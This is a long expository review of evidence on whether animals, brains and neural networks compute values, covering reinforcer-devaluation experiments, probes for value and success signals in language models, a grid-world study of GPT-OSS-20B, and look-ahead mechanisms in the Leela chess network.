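Psychologists have tested animals in this way for more than four decades. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press the lever again but received no food, the first group pressed less than the control group. A follow-up test confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong in both groups.

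The design depends on withholding the food during the test. Otherwise, the rats could learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a stored response would fade. Without it, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned separately about the food.

Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it declines after its outcome is devalued and *habitual* if it continues. Daw and colleagues link goal-directed action to search through a model of the task, and habit to cached values. In the experiments they discuss, moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after the food was devalued, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum prevented the shift to habit. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. These results suggest that a rat can use either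 kind of control for the same action.

The amount of practice does not by itself determine whether behavior is goal-directed or habitual. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food by pressing a lever only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, they still pressed less once the food was devalued (made unappealing), although about 360 rewards can create a habit when the lever works all the time. Pressing did become habitual when the rats earned food in every tone, but not when they earned it in only half of them. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions when the reward is predictable. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats were insensitive to devaluation after two or eight sessions, sensitive after 16,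 and insensitive again after 31.

Insensitivity can also mean that the devaluation failed. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sugar water. The rats pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again after the illness, which suggests that the others had not yet learned that they disliked it. Other experiments found an effect without the second taste.

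The same problem may have misled researchers who study people. In several experiments, participants worked for snacks and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Many kept working for that snack after only a day of training, and some researchers concluded that habits form very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected in *The evaluation of devaluation* that people simply wanted the snack for later, so they used money instead and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly adapted their behaviour. The other 36 rated the devalued reward as more attractive than the first group did and adapted less, though most still shifted in the right direction. An experimenter who edits a network's estimate of an outcome likewise has to confirm that the edit worked before concluding that the network acts out of habit.

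### Options that the network does not choose

An evaluator must score at least two options to compare them. If the network scores only the option it chooses, it may compute that score after choosing, as a forecast of the result. In the corridor, when the agent is in cell 3, an evaluator must represent B's score of 0.437 as well as A's 0.729, even though the agent walks to A.

But a policy also gives a number to every action. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns a policy directly may end up with action strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Partway through training, they might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2. The last two actions are equally good, but their strengths are far apart, so nobody could recover the amounts of juice from these numbers.

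A more informative experiment improves a losing option slightly, but not enough for it to win. Raising B's worth from 0.6 to 0.65 should raise B's score in every cell of the corridor without changing any moves. A signal that tracks only the choice should not change.

An evaluator that considers options one at a time might still fail the test, because it may keep only a running comparison. Hayden and Niv report that when subjects see two offers in sequence, neural activity during the second offer reflects the difference in value between them.

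### Editing the signal

If a signal represents A's worth and the network uses it to choose, lowering the signal far enough should make the network stop choosing A. In the corridor, the network should switch to B at cell 5 once A's represented worth falls below 0.914, at cell 4 below 0.741, at cell 3 below 0.6, at cell 2 below 0.486 and at cell 1 below 0.394.

However, the edit may have changed something other than A's worth. If B is on the right, an edit that only pushes the agent to the right will also send it to B. Even the order in which the cells switch may not reveal this, because a stored policy that is least certain in cell 5 would switch there first. Swapping the exits is a better control. Lowering A's worth should then send the agent left, towards B, while a push to the right would still send it right.

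An edit that has no effect does not rule out an evaluator either. The probe may have missed the activations that matter, as one of the Sokoban probes partly did, or another part of the network may carry the same information.

### Does the brain compute values?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain contains an evaluator. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, respond in proportion to how much an animal likes an offer. According to one influential theory, the brain gives each option a value on a common scale and chooses by comparing these values.

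Hayden and Niv argue that the brain usually does not compute the values of options when choosing between them. They accept that people can compute such values when necessary, but think doing so is difficult and often pointless. A very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals and people often learn policies directly. In *actor-critic* learning, for example, a critic estimates the value of each state, and the errors in its estimates are used to train an actor, which picks actions without using any values. Networks with a value head and a separate policy head have a similar division.

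One cited experiment is hard to explain with stored values. People learned which of two options was better at earning rewards and, separately, which of two others was better at avoiding punishments. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing one, although an option that sometimes brings a reward is clearly worth more than one that sometimes brings a punishment. A learned policy explains this, because they had learned to favour that option in its original pair.

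Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings. In a 1999 study of monkeys, neurons responded weakly to an offer when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same offer when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Hayden and Niv also object more generally that, since researchers infer values from choices, anything that influences choices, including attention and habit, will correlate with value.

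*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) summarizes evidence for three groups of neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, which encode the value of an offer, the value of the chosen option and the identity of the chosen option. It reports that this encoding does not depend on the alternatives, contrary to the 1999 finding. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* (2021) reports that offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex combine all the attributes that matter for the choice, including the cost of the action. This is closer to a common scale than a code for juice type would be. In recordings from people with epilepsy, *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023) found some sites that tracked the value of a snack and others whose activity also depended on the value of earlier offers,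 which suggests that the 1999 finding and the case for value cells may both be partly right.

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) also provided causal evidence in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, using electrical stimulation to link these neurons to choice. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes the recordings and stimulation results together as "a long-sought validation for the construct of value". The stimulation results resolve the objection that the evidence is only correlational, but they are less decisive about what the neurons encode, since stimulating a signal for preference or attention could also bias choices.

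Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex has produced conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, inactivated the middle part of this region in rats and found that the rats' choices between goods did not change. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The inactivation disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task, so it did work. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that several other brain regions also represent value and influence decisions, so the loss of one region might not show in the animal's choices.

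### Algorithms that turn out to be heuristics

Good performance on a task that seems to require an algorithm is weak evidence that a network has learned one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps. In Llama3-8B, the neurons that most affected the answer, about 200 per layer or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

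Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such rules each add a little to the logit of 158, until it is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule of this kind.

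Nikankin and colleagues then removed neurons to test this account. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. They also tested versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined. The rules therefore did not replace an earlier algorithm, at least once the model had become good at arithmetic. They acknowledge that they defined the types of rule themselves, and that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

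A study of a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello also found many heuristics. Heuristics are common, but training doesn't always produce them. Small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, have learned proper algorithms.

An ensemble of heuristics can closely resemble an evaluator. In the arithmetic models, every possible answer receives a total on one scale, including the answers the model does not output, and editing a total would change the output. A chess network could likewise add up scores for each move from many heuristics without rating any resulting position. A better test is to change how much an outcome is worth, because the heuristics' scores for moves might not change in response.

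An evaluator can consist of heuristics. Shannon's piece values are crude rules, but his chess program used them to score and compare the positions that moves lead to. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar and successful model of how people play four-in-a-row. The model scores positions by counting features such as unfinished rows, and uses these scores to search a tree of moves.

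### Extra thinking time

A player that searches should improve with more time, because it can examine more options or look further ahead, whereas a simple lookup gains nothing from extra time. Sokoban networks solve more levels when given extra computation before the first move. Kuperwajs and colleagues review similar evidence from human chess. In some experiments, players had to move quickly or count backwards while thinking, which should hinder search more than pattern recognition. Both handicaps hurt experts more than novices. In a study of more than 12 million online games, players thought longer in positions where deeper calculation offered a larger benefit, and stronger players did this more.

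But many computations take time without comparing options. In long division, more time gives more correct digits, although there is only one procedure. A network could use extra steps to carry information across the board, extend a single plan, or repair that plan where it hits a wall. The human evidence is also mixed. Other studies found no difference in search between experts and novices, and attributed expertise to pattern recognition.

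Researchers have to look at the activations during the extra steps to find out whether the network is using them to search. If it is, they should find at least two candidate plans with scores, and the network's choice should switch when one score overtakes the other.

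## Value and success signals decoded from activations

Much of the evidence that networks carry signals of value comes from probes, which show that information is present but not that the network uses it. A network that estimates its chance of success might use the estimate to choose between options or to decide whether to check its work, or it might not use the estimate at all.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

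DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for humanlike play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) trained probes to predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the network's activations. The probes predicted many of these concepts accurately. Many of the concepts became decodable at around the same stage of training, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

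*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts in AlphaZero that human players do not already have. The researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another AI agent, turned them into puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters. A concept that helps another player must contain useful chess knowledge, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

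AlphaZero is an awkward case for the question of value orderings because its designers gave it a value head, and concepts such as king safety may serve only to compute that head's output. Most language models have no value head, so a value signal in one would be more surprising.

### Predicting success before the answer begins

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used a probe to estimate the value of an unfinished answer, which they define as the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it keeps writing. The probe is a small two-layer network that reads one layer's activations and outputs the estimate, V.

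They trained the probe by *temporal-difference learning*, in which each estimate learns from the next one. Let s_t be the question plus the first t tokens of the answer, where a token is a word or part of a word. Let r be 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The error after each new token is

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}),

and the error after the last token, T, is

δ_{T+1} = r − V(s_T).

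Training minimizes the sum of squared errors. The discount γ is 0.99999, so the length of an answer hardly matters. If the estimate jumps from 0.4 to 0.7 at some token, the error is about +0.3, and training pulls the two estimates closer together. The final error is the difference between the last estimate and the actual result, so training pulls the whole series of estimates toward that result.

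Xu and colleagues then tested the probe at s_0, where the model has read the question but written nothing. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher reading to a random question the model will get right than to a random one it will get wrong. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When they removed the probe's least important inputs step by step, the AUC did not fall significantly, even with less than 1% of the inputs left. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*. A "neuron" here is one number in the list of activations that passes from layer to layer. The pattern held across Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and across mathematics, science questions, coding and instruction-following.

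The value neurons forecast success only modestly well, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. A linear probe on all the activations scored 0.60, and asking the model how confident it was scored 0.52. But question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The comparison also favored the value neurons, because their scores come from whichever degree of pruning worked best. Much of the signal could therefore reflect how hard a question looks. A probe on the output of a separate text encoder would have been a stronger baseline than question length. At the end of a finished answer, the AUC is mostly above 0.8, but by then the probe can pick up signs of trouble in the model's working.

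Xu and colleagues motivate their search with the soft-optimal formula and suggest that a capable policy may implicitly contain values. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof. It is a weak one because any V is compatible with a given policy, so the evidence has to come from their experiments.

The researchers compared the value neurons of Qwen-2.5-7B with those of two models that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The top 1% in the original and in each descendant overlapped by roughly 44%, far more than expected by chance. So the signal, whatever it represents, seems to predate the training on rewards.

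### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model depends on these neurons, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% in one layer at a time and tested the model on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The intact model solved 75.2%. Accuracy fell to 37.0% with layer 2 zeroed in this way, 13.6% with layer 3, 29.4% with layer 4 and 1.2% with layer 5, an average of 20.3%. When they zeroed random neurons instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%. They also trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token, and zeroing the neurons it relied on did not reduce accuracy.

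The damage was much smaller on questions that only require recalling a fact. This comparison used layer 2.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Intact model | Value neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

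These large effects show that the neurons matter for reasoning, but it is much less clear that they matter because they carry an estimate of success. A model that lost only this estimate might fail to detect its mistakes, but it should still be able to do most of the mathematics. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage. The contrast with factual recall doesn't rule this out, because recalling a fact takes only a few tokens, while a mathematical solution can run to thousands, giving small errors time to build up.

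Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and name two confounds. A probe trained on a different sample of the model's answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with those that have unusually large activations, which could be important for reasons unrelated to value. To test this, they zeroed several known groups of unusual activations and weights. The largest resulting drop in MATH500 accuracy was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for zeroing the value neurons in the same layer. This is some evidence against the second confound, but they still list it as unresolved. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

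A more direct test would be to raise or lower the estimate and check whether the model's behavior changes as the new estimate predicts. Xu and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Signals of surprise

In animals, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Xu and colleagues looked for similar neurons in the model. They split answers into paragraphs and, at each break, had the model complete the answer several times. The share of correct completions estimates the value at that point, and the change from one break to the next measures how much the latest paragraph helped or hurt. A second probe learned to predict this change, again from a small set of neurons, which they called *dopamine neurons*.

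One of these neurons peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a logical error, but the overall relationship is weak. The average rank correlation across layers in one model was 0.28, even though Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

The signal is still useful. In another experiment, three models each wrote four versions of every next paragraph, and the researchers kept the one with the highest dopamine probe reading. This raised the models' average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the researchers picked a version at random. As with the chess networks that predict action values, the rule for choosing the highest value is outside the network.

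Surprise signals drive learning in animals, but a language model answering a question can learn only from the text in its context, because its weights do not change. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) studied this kind of learning in Llama 3 70B. In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two places, then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 30 rounds with its earlier choices and rewards in the prompt. A learning algorithm that takes future rewards into account fitted the model's choices better than one that considers only the next reward.

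Demircan and colleagues then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the simulated learner's surprise signal. Setting that feature to zero made Llama play significantly worse, which is better evidence that Llama uses the feature than the correlation is. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a simulated agent learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid. Several features correlated at 0.75 or higher with that agent's surprise signal, and setting four of them to zero made Llama's predictions less accurate.

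In the grid task, the values belonged to the agent whose moves Llama was predicting, so the results do not show that Llama itself values rewards. A third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next one, and its features again matched a temporal-difference signal, this time for learning which points tend to follow which. Temporal-difference learning can therefore be used to learn such patterns as well as to learn about rewards. Even a system that does learn values this way learns cached values, which do not update immediately when an outcome's value changes.

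### A forecast of success is not a preference for it

The value neurons estimate whether an answer will match the answer key. A model trained to answer incorrectly would need the same estimate, so the estimate alone does not show a preference for correct answers. It would be part of a value ordering only if it helped the model choose among several options.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) came close to testing this in *The Value Axis*. They wrote conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. Once the player knows the rule, its activations change partway through a paragraph, when the text satisfies the rule. Jiang and colleagues call the direction of the average change in Qwen3-8B's activations the *value axis*.

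On competition mathematics, readings along this axis are higher when the model says its answer is correct, and they drop just before it writes something like "Wait" and changes course. The readings are also higher for working code than for the same code with its lines shuffled. The axis affects behaviour too, since steering the reading down makes the model backtrack more, and steering it up makes the model carry on and give less explanation of its code.

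Jiang and colleagues tested whether Qwen also uses this signal to choose between options. They trained copies of the model to prefer one word in a list. When they put each word in turn into the model's reply, the preferred word had the highest reading in 36% of cases, up from 21% before training. But the readings did not rise in the same way for the words in the user's list, which the model reads before choosing. Raising a word's reading there also did not make the model pick it more often. A signal used to evaluate the options should have shown both effects. Jiang and colleagues infer that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable a word is.

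The readings on ordinary requests fit this interpretation. Among 55,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, the lowest readings included "is Taiwan China?", and the highest came from requests to extract a number from a passage in a fixed format, a task where the model has good reason to be confident. Jiang and colleagues cite other studies that also found signs of confidence. Afzal and colleagues (2025) could predict from a model's activations, before it had finished reasoning, whether it would reach the right answer. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that a model stores its confidence near the answer and retrieves it when asked.

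The axis may still help the model choose between two options, carrying on and starting again. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, considers this possibility for a related signal. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained a small language model on emoji mazes and found a direction that separates rewarded endings from punished ones. The direction also tracks correct answers to unrelated questions, and steering along it makes the model backtrack. Williams suggests that such a signal might represent the relative value of persisting, with the model switching once the signal falls below a threshold, which would make it a very small evaluator. But he points out that Han and colleagues report no separate values for different actions or routes, and that a simple alarm triggered by signs of error would produce the same backtracking.

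Williams makes a similar distinction about pleasure and displeasure, his main concern. A cool-headed chess player can keep track of how well a game is going without feeling much either way. However, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered models into states associated with good or bad feeling, switched the steering off, and found that the states still affected the models' choices. Stronger steering had a larger effect. Some internal signals of good and bad therefore do more than forecast, although a general push towards or away from something could produce this effect without a score for each option. The best candidate for such scores is a probe for preferences between tasks, since steering along it changed which task one model chose.

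### A language model in a grid world

Researchers know the best move and the value of every square in a grid world, which makes it easier to distinguish a forecast from an evaluator. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved towards a goal in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly, and picked one move at a time.

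The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes had a significant effect on performance. This rules out a strong habit such as moving right, but not heuristics in general, because a rule such as "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" works equally well in a rotated grid.

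In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its moves alone can't show whether it has stored a response to keys or gives the key some value of its own when comparing routes.

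The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. Given the activations and the coordinates of a square, a two-layer probe identified what was in the square about 70% of the time. Its accuracy on 11 × 11 grids was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The two-layer probe placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but was poor at finding walls.

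The decoded map might explain some of the model's mistakes, since 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the map were accurate. Overall, however, about 87% of the model's moves were right in the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map, and most moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid. The decoded map is therefore often less accurate than the information the model uses, and some of the "false beliefs" may be probe errors.

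Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so its prediction for one move could not inform the next. It predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time from activations after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before reasoning. It was less accurate on longer plans, getting all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, from activations before reasoning. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but that baseline is easy to beat because an agent heading for a goal often repeats the same move.

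The finding closest to a value signal is that probes could predict the length of the shortest route to the goal, with an average error of about three steps (2.67 for the best probe). These probes are also rough probes for value, because distance determines the optimal value in these grids. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and each step multiplies that by γ, a square d steps away is worth γ^d.

But distance no longer tracks value once the goal's worth changes. In the corridor with two exits, cell 3 is three steps from both, yet A is the better choice. If the goal became a trap, its distance would stay the same but the best move would reverse. A network could represent distance as a fact about the grid, just as it represents the goal's position.

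To choose a move by value, the model would also have to compare the squares it could move to. Each step changes the distance by one, so a good move and a bad one lead to squares whose distances differ by two. The probes' average error of three steps is too large to reveal that difference. The model may have more precise information than the probes recovered, but the researchers decoded only the distance from the agent's current square. Some of the probes' accuracy may also come from the size of the grid, since larger grids tend to have longer routes.

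The researchers also tried activation patching, moving the agent or the goal so that a different move became correct and copying activations between the two versions of the grid. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens that described the altered squares. Copying all the layers at once did change it. But copying every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is close to giving the model the other grid as input, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's choice depends on the distance that the probes decoded.

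## Interventions in chess networks

Chess is convenient for testing whether a network uses representations of the future, because an engine can find the right move in almost any position and the moves that should follow it. Most experiments have used the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. Researchers have found future moves represented inside the network and shown that its choices depend on them. They have also found thousands of positions where the right move ranks first in an intermediate layer but the network plays a different one.

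### How Leela's network works

Leela's network is a transformer, the same kind of network as a language model, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of chunks of text. Each square has its own list of 768 activations, which 15 layers update in turn. In each layer, 24 *attention heads* pass information between squares, and then a *feed-forward* part processes each square separately. Researchers can therefore edit the activations of one square, such as h4, without editing those of the other 63.

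The policy head scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. The value head combines the activations of all 64 squares.

When Leela plays as a full engine, a search program outside the network runs it on many positions. At each position s in its tree, the program follows the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

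P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for the move, and Q(s,a) is the average score that the value head has given to positions reached through it. N(s,a) is the number of times the engine has visited the move, N(s) is the sum of these counts over all moves from s, and c sets the weight of the second term. The engine tries a move with few visits if the policy head gives it a high probability. As visits build up, the choice depends mainly on the value head's scores. After the search, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

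Training uses the same search. The policy head learns to predict the share of visits each move received, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. The policy head therefore has to reproduce, in a single pass, the result of a search that compares values. The network could do this by learning which kinds of move the search tends to pick, or by carrying out some of the search's computation in its layers.

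In DeepMind's searchless chess model, values relate to moves more simply, because an outside rule always plays the move with the highest predicted value. Ruoss and colleagues trained the largest version, with 270 million weights, on 15.3 billion rated moves. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. On the same puzzles, a Leela network's policy head solved 88.6% by itself. Choosing the legal move that led to the position its value head rated best solved 95.9%, and a search with 400 simulations solved 99.6%. Leela's value head therefore leads to better moves than its policy head does, provided that a procedure outside the network compares the values.

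The DeepMind system chooses moves by value alone, so its odd moves can be traced to its values. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it takes, so the system's ordering ranks all certain wins equally and does not favour finishing the game. In one game, a small version of the network could force mate in three moves or in five, and it chose the slower mate. In such positions the system may switch plans from move to move, and it sometimes draws a won game.

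### A future move on its own square

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which shallow rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and removed every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also removed the puzzles Leela got wrong, since Leela might have been looking ahead along some other line that nobody could identify. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Jenner and colleagues count both sides' moves, so in the knight puzzle the knight's move to g6 is the first, the pawn's capture is the second, and the rook's move to h4 is the third.

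They then used activation patching, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from a slightly changed board on which Leela gave the right move a probability below 10%. They measured the effect in *log odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move.

In the early layers, the square that differed between the two boards mattered most. In the last layers, it was the target square of the first move, which the policy head uses to compute part of that move's score. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from the target square of the third move, which is h4 in the knight puzzle. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found that the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

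The information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the knight's move. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) stood out among the network's 360 attention heads. An attention head has a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which sets how much information passes from one to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

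Leela might still be relying on a stored pattern. It might have learned that an open path to h4 is a good sign when the enemy king is short of squares, and might store that sign on h4 without computing what happens after the rook arrives. Another experiment makes this less likely. Many of Leela's heads mainly connect squares that a particular piece could travel between: 22 heads follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there, and they kept the link to the square where that piece now stands. In the knight puzzle, this would remove information about what a rook on h4 attacks but keep the information that the rook can get there.

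The block lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose winning line continues past the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square, had little effect. Leela's choice therefore depends on what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet.

Jenner and colleagues modelled their 92%-accurate probe on L12H12. The probe scores each square by combining its activations with those of the first move's target square through learned weights. It predicts that the third move will land on the highest-scoring square.

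Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so their results are all consistent with a network that traces one promising line and plays its first move if the line works, without scoring any other line. They did not work out the full mechanism, and they chose unusually hard positions, so ordinary moves may depend much less on look-ahead. Their filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles, where zeroing the single weight in L12H12 does less damage than zeroing all the others.

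A more literal search for future positions found nothing consistent. Researchers trained a decoder to rebuild the current board from an early layer of an AlphaZero chess network, then applied it to later layers to look for positions the network was considering. The method had worked on networks that predict how many cells will be alive after a few steps of the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation. There, the decoded grids had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true ones. In chess, the decoder often produced the current board with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but not reliably.

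The AlphaZero network may not look ahead. But if it stores future moves as Leela does, as information attached to single squares, a decoder for complete boards would miss them.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. A pattern has one digit per move, and each new square gets the next digit. The knight puzzle has the pattern 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third lands on another. Leela's behaviour varied greatly with the pattern. L12H12 mattered most for 112, while no single head had a strong effect in patterns 122 and 123.

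Cruz also found that Leela's look-ahead reaches past the third move. In puzzles with the pattern 11223, the opponent captures two pieces in a row and the fifth move then lands on a new square. Patching that square had a strong effect on the first move. In the pattern 11233, the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to, and patching it had almost no effect. Cruz suggests that L12H12 responds to the same patterns whether they occur in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which would be a more general mechanism than separate rules for the third and fifth moves. A probe could predict the seventh move's square better than chance, but with low accuracy, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

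Cruz then studied alternatives in 609 puzzles where two first moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of around one half. Patching the target square of one option's *third* move often raised the probability of the other option's *first* move. In the knight puzzle, this would be like corrupting the network's information about h4 and seeing it switch from the knight move to a different plan. When both options had the 112 pattern, L12H12 carried information back along each line separately.

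This is the best evidence from these experiments that Leela represents the consequences of more than one move at a time. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares those consequences. The policy head turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability. Leela could therefore process two lines separately, with each line affecting only its own move's score until the scores are converted to probabilities. The scores would then depend on future events, which an ordinary list of move preferences need not do, but they would still be scores for moves rather than outcomes. Cruz also leaves open whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

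*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how separate these lines are in BT4, a newer Leela network. Lin and colleagues trained substitutes for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Like a sparse autoencoder, each substitute uses only a few features at a time. Many of the features have a clear meaning, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square". For each candidate move, Lin and colleagues suppressed features one at a time and measured how the move's probability changed. The most influential features and their effects on one another form that move's *pathway*.

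The pathways of the network's two leading moves had little in common. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each move and found that, on average, 7.05% of the features in either set were in both. The overlap was 1.63% when the network clearly favoured one move and 8.39% when it had no clear favourite. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. Influence also stayed mostly within a pathway. In positions with a clear favourite, suppressing an earlier feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, and features in the other move's pathway by 1.8%.

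Lin and colleagues conclude that the network considers moves in parallel, which is consistent with a policy head that scores each move from its own two squares. Their results fit side-by-side processing of two lines better than a comparison between them, but do not rule out a shared scoring method. The overlap was highest, at 13.7%, when both moves began on the same square, which suggests that it depends partly on where features are active. If the network applied the same scoring procedure around each move's squares, the two runs might look like separate pathways.

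Two features in the last layer resemble values. One tends to be active across the chessboard when the network predicts a value above 0.8, and the other when it predicts a value below −0.8. But both describe the current position as a whole, and they are active just before the value head, which uses this information to make its prediction. Nothing indicates that they help choose a move.

The network can weigh moves strangely. In one position that Lin and colleagues examined in detail, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Some of the features behind the queen move do make sense. One set represents that White's bishop supports the queen on h7, and strong steering against it cut the move's probability to 0.7%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends.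 When Lin and colleagues switched it on for h7, as if the rook could recapture there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

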